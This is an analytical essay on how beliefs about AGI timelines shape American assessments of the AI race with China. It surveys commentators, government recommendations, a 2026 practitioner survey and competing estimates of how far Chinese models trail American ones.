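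### Aschenbrenner and the value of two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a short lead would be decisive.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts its technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence, applied to military research, could compress a century of progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's 20 or 30. If AI systems improved themselves quickly enough,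 he thinks even a few months might suffice.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on military research speeding up. At the ordinary pace, a two-year lead amounts to only two years of normal progress, and armies often live with gaps that size. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage requires nothing miraculous. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines with better sensors and sending in mouse-sized drones. Fearon's point that nobody could rehearse such a strike is a serious objection, and faster invention doesn't remove it.

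He rated China's models in 2024 as equal at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he saw a clear way for China to catch up. It could already make chips of the generation that Nvidia had used for its A100 processor, and it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He thought American algorithms might give as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but that security at the laboratories was so poor that China could steal them, or steal a finished model.

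Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to make an all-out effort once it "wakes up to AGI", and he wanted Washington to plan on that assumption. His estimate is hard to test because weak Chinese models can be taken as a sign that Beijing has not woken up yet, and strong ones as a sign that it has. Almost no Chinese release would give someone who reasons this way much reason to change their estimate.

He wanted the laboratories to secure their secrets at once and the United States to build enormous computing clusters and the power stations to run them. He hoped the democracies would have a long enough lead to pause for six months, if necessary, to make their systems safe. He dismissed a safety treaty with China as fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily.

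Of Aschenbrenner's arguments, the case for urgent secrecy depends most on AGI being near. In 2024 he believed that the laboratories were already developing the key algorithms for AGI. If AGI still needs ideas that nobody has had, a spy that year would have stolen methods for making products that were soon out of date. The theft would still hurt American companies, but it would not decide which country leads this century. Aschenbrenner has since put money behind his forecast. According to Transformer, he started an investment fund, said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies.

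### The commission's Manhattan Project

A few months later, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report also recommended that Congress let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Transformer notes that one of them, Jacob Helberg, is an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces.

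The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence. The recommendation does not say when AGI will arrive or how long the winner's lead would last, although the comparison with the atomic bomb implies that coming first matters a great deal.

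The evidence for the recommendation was also thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by critical technology. That describes general competition in 2024, but doesn't show that AGI was within reach or that China was trying to build it. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence "threadbare". This is a fair criticism of the recommendation as printed, which consists of a definition and two measures.

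A distant AGI would weaken the case for a crash programme more than for any other policy, because the programme's whole purpose is to reach AGI before anybody else. If AGI were 20 years away, the DX rating would keep delaying orders for the same chips and electrical equipment from other customers, including other military projects.

Members of the commission were still promoting the project to Axios (2025) in February 2025, but by November it was no longer the commission's top recommendation. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the new first priority was a single agency for economic statecraft, combining the offices that handle export controls and sanctions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also asks Congress to require tracking technology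 in export-controlled chips. For the most advanced chips that are not banned outright, it recommends that Chinese customers rent access through the cloud instead of buying the hardware. Washington can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot recall one that has been sold, so this policy makes sense whether AGI is near or far.

The commission had meanwhile shifted its race language to quantum computing. It called for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030 and warned that being first could have irreversible consequences, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that the world's networks depend on. It also said that, for the purposes of the recommendation, it presumed China was racing to build such a machine and probably hiding its most advanced work. The AGI recommendation had given neither a date nor an explicit presumption for readers to dispute.

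Another of the 2025 recommendations, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like the AGI project remains there.

### Buchanan's case for a lead

Buchanan said in an interview about six weeks after leaving the White House, published as *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would quite exist within four years, but he expected something like it. As evidence, he mentioned "trend lines" he had watched from inside the government, when he had no company's interests to serve.

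The danger Buchanan described is serious, but it is much narrower than Aschenbrenner's and far short of world conquest. He began with cyber operations and intelligence analysis. The United States collects far more satellite images than its analysts can look at, so a state with better AI would learn more from the intelligence it already has. Better AI would also find weaknesses in software faster. Buchanan thinks this could eventually favour defenders, who could check their code before releasing it, but he expects a dangerous period first, especially for old power systems and mainframes. He does not want China to have these abilities while the United States lacks them.

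He gave no figure for how long a lead would last. He hoped the chip controls would slow China enough for the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety, perhaps in coordination with the Chinese. In the later ChinaTalk interview he said that a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and that the country gets no credit if it wastes that time. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented and the Germans learned to use. On this view, China could gain the military advantage even if an American company reached AGI first.

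The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which shook the American stock market, did not change Buchanan's mind. He told Klein that V3, the underlying model released a month earlier, was the more impressive advance and R1 an unsurprising extension of it. He wanted tighter export controls because, he said, American companies were finding similar efficiencies and DeepSeek still lacked chips. Klein objected that choking off the central technology of the next era was "pretty damn antagonistic" and might make China a more intense competitor. Buchanan, whose academic work was about how states misread each other, replied that refusing to sell something is not a declaration of war.

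If AGI were distant, Buchanan could still defend the controls on the grounds he gave ChinaTalk, but he would find it harder to say how much they are worth. Lost sales and a more hostile China are easier to accept if the next few years are unusually important. Over 20 years, the time he wants to buy would also give China time to learn to make its own chips.

### Whether the companies sold the idea

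Transformer claims that AI companies have promoted the race with China to win contracts, investment and looser regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and says they tie every proposal to the rivalry. It accepts that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it. The article includes no reply from OpenAI or Altman.

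Buchanan had answered a similar charge in his interview with Klein. He said he never received "discrete individual policy lobbying" from the laboratories. By his account, they told the government that the technology was coming sooner than officials thought and that it should get ready, and they asked in particular for more energy supplies. He added that they had not known in advance that the White House would require them to share safety test results, and that some were unhappy about the requirement.

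His answer covers requests for particular favours, but not a subtler kind of influence. If a company persuades an adviser that AGI is two years away, she may come to favour the policies it wants without being asked. The same would happen if the company were right. Klein recommended Buchanan to listeners partly because he was not connected to an AI laboratory. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other companies, which he disclosed.

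### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed recent case for acting on a short timeline. A month earlier, the company had given selected partners its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts soon.

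Its argument for a lasting lead starts with chips. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei makes only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI that helps with the research speeds up the cycle. This is the kind of self-reinforcing lead that Sytsma modelled. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because Chinese companies get American chips, by smuggling them or using data centres abroad, and train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

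Anthropic therefore wants stronger enforcement against smuggling, an end to remote access through foreign data centres, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to clarify that copying models in this way is illegal, and the government to promote exports of American AI. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Washington does these things and American models widen their lead. In the other, it does not, and China comes close enough to the American level to use AI for hacking and repression on a new scale and to sell cheap systems to much of the world.

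Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It thinks the competition also depends on adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability, and it accepts that China could make up for slightly worse models by using them better. But the urgency of its case still depends on when AI starts to speed up its own development. If that does not happen around 2028, a 12-month lead in that year would matter about as much as a 12-month lead in any other, and China would have longer to build a chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing started spending heavily on chips years before the export controls and has made little progress in advanced computing. That is good evidence about the next two years but weaker evidence about the next fifteen.

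### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded within weeks in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs, appealing to private knowledge and ignoring contrary evidence. He lists seven assumptions, and the ones about when AGI will arrive and the speed of adoption matter most to a threat estimate.

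Ding points out that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has always heard that AGI was two years away. Past failed forecasts are a good reason to be less confident in the next one. But the comparison with Amodei's prediction is weak evidence that Anthropic has moved its date, because the company wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" in 2028, which is consistent with an arrival in 2027.

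Ding's stronger objection is to Anthropic's claim that a state could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electrification took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, even an AGI built in 2028 might have little effect on the balance of power for years, and an official who expects AGI by then would lower her estimate of the rival's threat without changing her forecast of when AGI will arrive.

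The best reply came from a reader of the newsletter, who had learned a lot from Ding's book but thought he had barely considered that AI might start to improve itself very quickly. Electricity could not improve itself, so we cannot rule this out from its history. Ding addresses the possibility briefly, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend their Fridays cleaning up the AI's poor work. He argues that if three people had to reorganise their jobs, a whole economy or army will need much longer to reorganise.

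That inference is reasonable for armies but may not hold for hacking, because a single intelligence agency could use a model to find software vulnerabilities without waiting for the rest of the state to change. Firefox's developers were quick to adopt Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that they used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding responds that the same work showed that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well protected, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders.

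Ding also thinks the controls would bring smaller benefits and higher costs if AI takes ten years or more to change national power. China would have time to develop its own advanced chips, and suppliers would have time to reorganize so that future American controls could not reach them.

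## Officials and advisers who doubt that AGI is near

Many people who doubt that AGI is near still worry about China. They fear that American companies will lose markets and that American factories and armed forces will fall behind in using AI, even if no single breakthrough decides the contest. Some have held senior posts. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, and Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy.

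### Reasons for doubt

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in the Foreign Affairs article *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon and expect AI to advance step by step, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their first argument is that AGI has no agreed definition, so a government racing towards it does not know where the finish line is. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, similarly complains that some definitions ask only for human-level intelligence and others for a new form of life. The lack of an agreed definition is a good reason against making AGI the goal of a crash programme, as the commission did in 2024, but it has little bearing on how soon very capable systems will arrive.

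Horowitz and Kahn also note that the models available in 2025 reasoned shallowly, had no long-term memory and could not keep learning after training. They thought GPT-5 looked like a normal advance, although Sam Altman had advertised it with a picture of the Death Star.

Some of this evidence now looks weaker, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking, appeared only eight months after GPT-5. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, still lists models' tendency to forget old tasks after training on new data and their limits in automating research. Such gaps show that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, but they are weaker evidence about whether it will arrive by 2031.

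In a New York Times opinion article, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, Schmidt and Xu (2025) cite a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. More than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. This result should make an adviser less confident that today's methods will produce AGI. It should have a smaller effect on her confidence that AGI is near, because somebody may invent a better method.

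Another worry is that officials who believe AGI is close will overreact. A Lawfare reply to Aschenbrenner warned that a three-year deadline could justify almost anything, including nationalising the laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers, and that such moves could stifle the work needed to make AI safe. That risk is a reason to ask for strong evidence before acting, but it doesn't make a short timeline any less likely.

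### Why the inventor may not win

Jeffrey Ding's criticism of Anthropic rests on a theory from his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that the most important technologies get their value from being used in many industries, so the advantage goes to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put them to use across the economy. This differs from the familiar view that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

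In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries. The United States still became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the mechanical engineers who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one American industry to the next. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan didn't because the United States had a much broader supply of people who could apply computing.

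Ding's cases are few, and in all of them a shortage of skilled people slowed adoption. This may be the weakest point of the comparison, because an AGI that could do an engineer's work would supply those skills, although it could not supply the machinery or the willingness to reorganise.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed most of life, but over decades and through human institutions. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the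 work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society resilient than try to stop powerful AI from spreading. They have since looked for common ground between their essay and "AI 2027".

In the formula, an adviser persuaded by this would lower P(D given E, F) and leave her feasibility belief alone.

Horowitz and Kahn combine both kinds of doubt. They point out that the German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford became the most prominent early leader in cars because of its innovations in production. The same pattern could work against the United States today if an American laboratory makes the key invention and a Chinese manufacturer leads in producing it.

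### What the sceptics fear from China

Horowitz and Kahn think China may already be ahead in adopting and using robots. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption of AI in particular industries by 2027, and Beijing wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. China also invests in AGI, but Horowitz and Kahn judge that it emphasizes using existing AI. They fear that the United States will build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI.

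Their remedies are correspondingly mundane. They want to train public employees to use AI, replace outdated data systems, spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon, and give university researchers access to computing power. They cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and hope that private companies will be less nervous about trying AI if the government learns to use it well. They still want officials to think about AGI, and note that money for research and electricity would help with both aims.

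Ding believes as firmly as they do that diffusion decides these contests, but he is less worried about China because its businesses have been slow to take up cloud computing. Perhaps both are right, since factory robots and office software are different measures of adoption. Better adoption figures could narrow this disagreement without anyone changing their mind about AGI.

Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, also for Foreign Affairs, objects mainly to the idea of a single finish line. He sees competition in four areas: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around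 10 per cent, yet the best Chinese models are almost as good as American ones for drafting, translation or routine code. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models around the world and builds AI into physical things. He recommends that Washington prepare for a long competition and talk to China about the risks they share.

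The worked example would miss most of this fear because it counted only a decisive advantage. If most governments in Asia and Africa ran on Chinese AI, Beijing could gain revenue, influence and perhaps access to other countries' data, but it still could not impose its will on Washington. One of the practitioners who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggested that the decisive competition might be over "which models become the default infrastructure" for governments, armed forces and businesses in third countries. A minister who takes this seriously needs a second estimate, with its own probability and harm, that would hardly depend on AGI.

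### Schmidt's change of emphasis

Eric Schmidt did as much as anyone to persuade Washington that AI was a race with China, so his August 2025 article with Xu attracted attention. A few months earlier he had written in the Wall Street Journal that systems as good as the world's top scientists were "likely by the end of the decade". In August, he and Xu wrote that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI, and that by fixating on it the United States risked falling behind China, which was more interested in using existing AI.

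The political scientist Henry Farrell put the two passages side by side in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter. He had earlier described a Washington consensus, largely Schmidt's work, that AGI was near, that a lead in it would be decisive, and that control of advanced chips was America's great advantage. Farrell, who doubts that AGI is near, argues that much of the rationale for this strategy fails if the bet on AGI is bad.

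Schmidt's other statements suggest a smaller change. In March 2025, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (Fortune, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* treated superhuman AI as a serious danger, but warned that approaching it like the Manhattan Project could backfire and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. He was therefore already against a crash programme. He was also already worried about Chinese applications in May, when he and Xu wrote about China's technology companies starting to pull ahead, in an article excerpted in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025).

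Schmidt remained interested in superintelligence. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reported that in July he was still discussing what it would take to achieve it. In September, Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reported his view that American chip restrictions had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies excelled at practical uses and made their models easier for other countries to adopt. The clear change in his public position was his date for AGI, which went from the end of the decade to "uncertain". He had always had more than one reason to fear Chinese AI, and with AGI less certain he gave more space to the reasons that didn't depend on it.

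### The Trump administration in public

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race" but, as Horowitz and Kahn note, avoided explicitly mentioning AGI. The following month David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly and leave everyone else behind. In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted one model improving itself into a "godlike superintelligence", but that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He called AGI overhyped, but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

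His observations are good evidence that nobody had a runaway lead in August 2025, when people were still doing most of the research. But they don't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive, because five companies could all reach it in the same month.

In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague and the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said of winning the race, "The metric is market share." He meant the market for chips, models and applications. He suggested counting the tokens (small pieces of text) that each country's models process, although this is hard to do for Chinese systems.

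Krishnan defended selling American chips to China, saying that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow it down. Amodei had argued at the same event that the chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Kahl agrees more with Amodei. He fears that Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 will help Chinese companies spread their cheaper technology around the world. Krishnan and Kahl both see a contest for markets abroad, but they give opposite advice on export controls. They disagree about whether Huawei's lost sales hold China back more than Nvidia's chips help it, and a forecast of AGI would not settle that.

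In January, Fortune (2026) reported another warning from Sacks, that pessimism about AI could make the country lose the race. The White House later became more cautious because it feared a specific capability, which officials can do whatever they believe about AGI. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos, apparently because it worried about the model's hacking abilities.

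On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents. The order's stated reason is that the new name better captures the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities" (Goel, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*). Trump's own explanation was "It's not artificial" (Mint, *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The existing legal definition of AI stands unless Congress changes it (Hindustan Times, *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*).

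The same day, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have internal teams and outside auditors check the safeguards, and have board committees review the results. These are sensible precautions for 2026 models, and a company could adopt all of them whether it expects AGI in 2028 or never.

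On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton oversees the agencies that produce National Intelligence Estimates, and he is now also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI. When he gives the president an estimate of Chinese AI, he will have a stake in the policy it might support.

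Clayton has so far talked mostly about present harms. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October he said developers are responsible for what their systems do, citing Anthropic's agents, which had submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. It also reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. In November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

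The administration's use of the term "super intelligence" doesn't reliably show what its officials expect from AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office changed its name on 13 November and kept its existing programmes. It also says that Marine Corps guidance uses "SI" for the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, so a programme classed as AI in August now counts as super intelligence. Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post quoted by RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), but he seems to have meant data centres, since he promised riches to the states that wanted to have "them".

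High-stakes decisions would be better evidence of what officials believe than a list of named skeptics. Allowing sales of H200 chips to China makes more sense if officials expect a long commercial contest than if they expect AGI in three years, but money and diplomacy could also explain it.

### How common each view is

The survey in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives some idea of how many American practitioners hold these views. The institute invited 350 people and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and the median government career was ten years. The institute defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and asked respondents for early, middle and late dates for their arrival.

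The median best guess was 2032, and 80 per cent of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. The 80 per cent is a share of respondents, not the group's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035. Someone whose middle date is 2032 gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then, so her feasibility belief would be a little below 0.5 for a five-year assessment begun during the survey and above 0.5 for a ten-year one. Both values are much nearer to the believer's 0.6 in the worked example than to the doubter's 0.05.

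Respondents agreed less about superintelligence. The median date for it was 2038, but 20 respondents thought AGI would never progress to superintelligence. This matters because many arguments for a decisive lead depend on AI continuing to improve well beyond human ability. Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

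A minority of respondents rejected the concepts of AGI and ASI. One didn't think they were "useful constructs to inform policy", and another thought the government could improve its capabilities without judging how likely either was. Several suspected companies of shaping the definitions to attract investment. Doubts about the technology did not always make respondents calm about it. One thought the country was vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating the risks.

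The sample was not representative, because the institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It acknowledges that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All were based in the United States, 16 answered in an interview, and some replied before Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and others after. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. People who think AGI is a distraction had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questionnaire, even for $150, so doubters are probably more common among American officials than among the 111 respondents.

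## The same Chinese progress read in two ways

Since January 2025, people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it have seen the same Chinese models and the same American decisions about chips, but have often reached opposite conclusions about policy. Their beliefs about whether AGI is near explain part of this, but they also disagree about facts, including how far behind Chinese companies are and why the gap is so small.

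### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for only $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, a record for the American stock market, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. Investors didn't need an opinion about AGI to sell Nvidia shares, because if companies could train good models on fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them.

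Ben Buchanan, who expected AGI soon, still wanted tighter export controls after DeepSeek released R1. If everyone learns the same ways to save computing power, the side with more chips stays ahead.

Alvin Graylin spent 35 years building American technology businesses in China and is now a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he describes DeepSeek's efficiency as an innovation "born of constraint" that export controls helped to produce. He adds that neither Beijing nor Washington knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025, which fits poorly with the view that Chinese AI is a single state-run project. He wants Washington to limit export controls to military threats and to dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons. He mainly disputes the idea that reaching AGI first would give a decisive advantage, since he thinks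 competitors would soon copy it, but he also calls the AGI finish line "elusive".

Buchanan and Graylin disagree here about a fact. A shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive and still left the company worse off than it would have been with more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho argues that laboratories with little computing power have no obvious reason to find better methods faster, because they can run fewer experiments. That seems right as a general rule, though DeepSeek may be a brilliant exception.

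R1 only matched what American companies could already do, so it was weak evidence about AGI itself. It was better evidence that an American lead would not last long. That could raise the threat estimate of someone who believes AGI is near, or lower it, as with the copied lead in the worked example.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from two to nine months, partly because they compare different things. In May, Epoch estimated that open-weight models take four months to catch up with closed ones. This isn't quite a comparison of China with the United States, since some Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, also keep models closed. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch finds that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is direct evidence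 about hacking but weak evidence about how well Chinese models do science or office work.

Graylin gives the shortest estimate. He writes that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three", but gives no method or source for either figure. The evidence he gives with it is mostly about popularity and price. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers rent models, were Chinese. A cheap model can rank high there even if it is some way behind the best models in capability.

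Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on tests by the company Artificial Analysis, a shortfall of 28 per cent. China had not fallen that far behind in seven weeks, because the three figures don't come from one consistent series, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and American companies had released new models. A percentage gap can also shrink because a test has become too easy. If two models answer nearly every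 question, their scores converge, even if one reached that level a year before the other.

Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem but relies on release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that the Chinese may well have private models that are "really, really good". An intelligence agency might be able to check these claims about unreleased models, but a forecast of AGI would not help to check them.

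The two sides also disagree about why the gap is so short. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which going by past experience should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute calculates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead, about six and a half months, through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of better ones. Graylin doubts that most Chinese advances come from copying, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers and laboratories everywhere distil one another's models. Both could be right, since Chinese companies could make many advances of their own and still gain six months from distillation.

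Recent delays in China support the institute's view. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed people who say that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late partly because of such safeguards. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

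### What six months is worth

Suppose both sides accepted that China was six months behind. An official who expects AGI by 2028, and thinks that AI will then speed up its own development, has good reason to be alarmed. Six months is about the usual interval between Moonshot's major releases, and the theft of one model could erase the lead. Such a short lead also limits how careful the leader can be. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

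ChinaTalk challenges Amodei's arithmetic without disputing that AI may become very powerful. It argues that Chinese companies save time and money by following closely behind American ones. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. For someone who accepts this, a six-month gap is fairly reassuring even if AGI is close, because part of it would survive a slowdown. The argument is weaker for research that depends little on American models, and it assumes that Chinese companies could not steal what the Americans were holding back.

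An official who expects AGI around 2040 can be calmer for a different reason. The United States is ahead and has time to improve security and build more data centres, and she would probably notice the gap closing before it mattered. The 2026 gap is also a poor guide to who will be ahead in 2040, since by Graylin's figures China made up about ten months within a few years.

The figure is almost irrelevant to an official who thinks AGI is a distraction. A hospital choosing software may be happy with a model that matches the best one from last spring, especially at about a tenth of the price, which is Graylin's estimate for the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year. The official would rather know how many hospitals have bought one of these models.

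David Sacks is a partial exception to this pattern. He had dismissed AGI as overhyped in 2025, yet 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". People who see the race as a competition for customers can also feel urgency, since buyers who settle on a cheap Chinese model may not come back. An adviser who hears that the gap is urgent should therefore ask whether the concern is AGI or losing customers.

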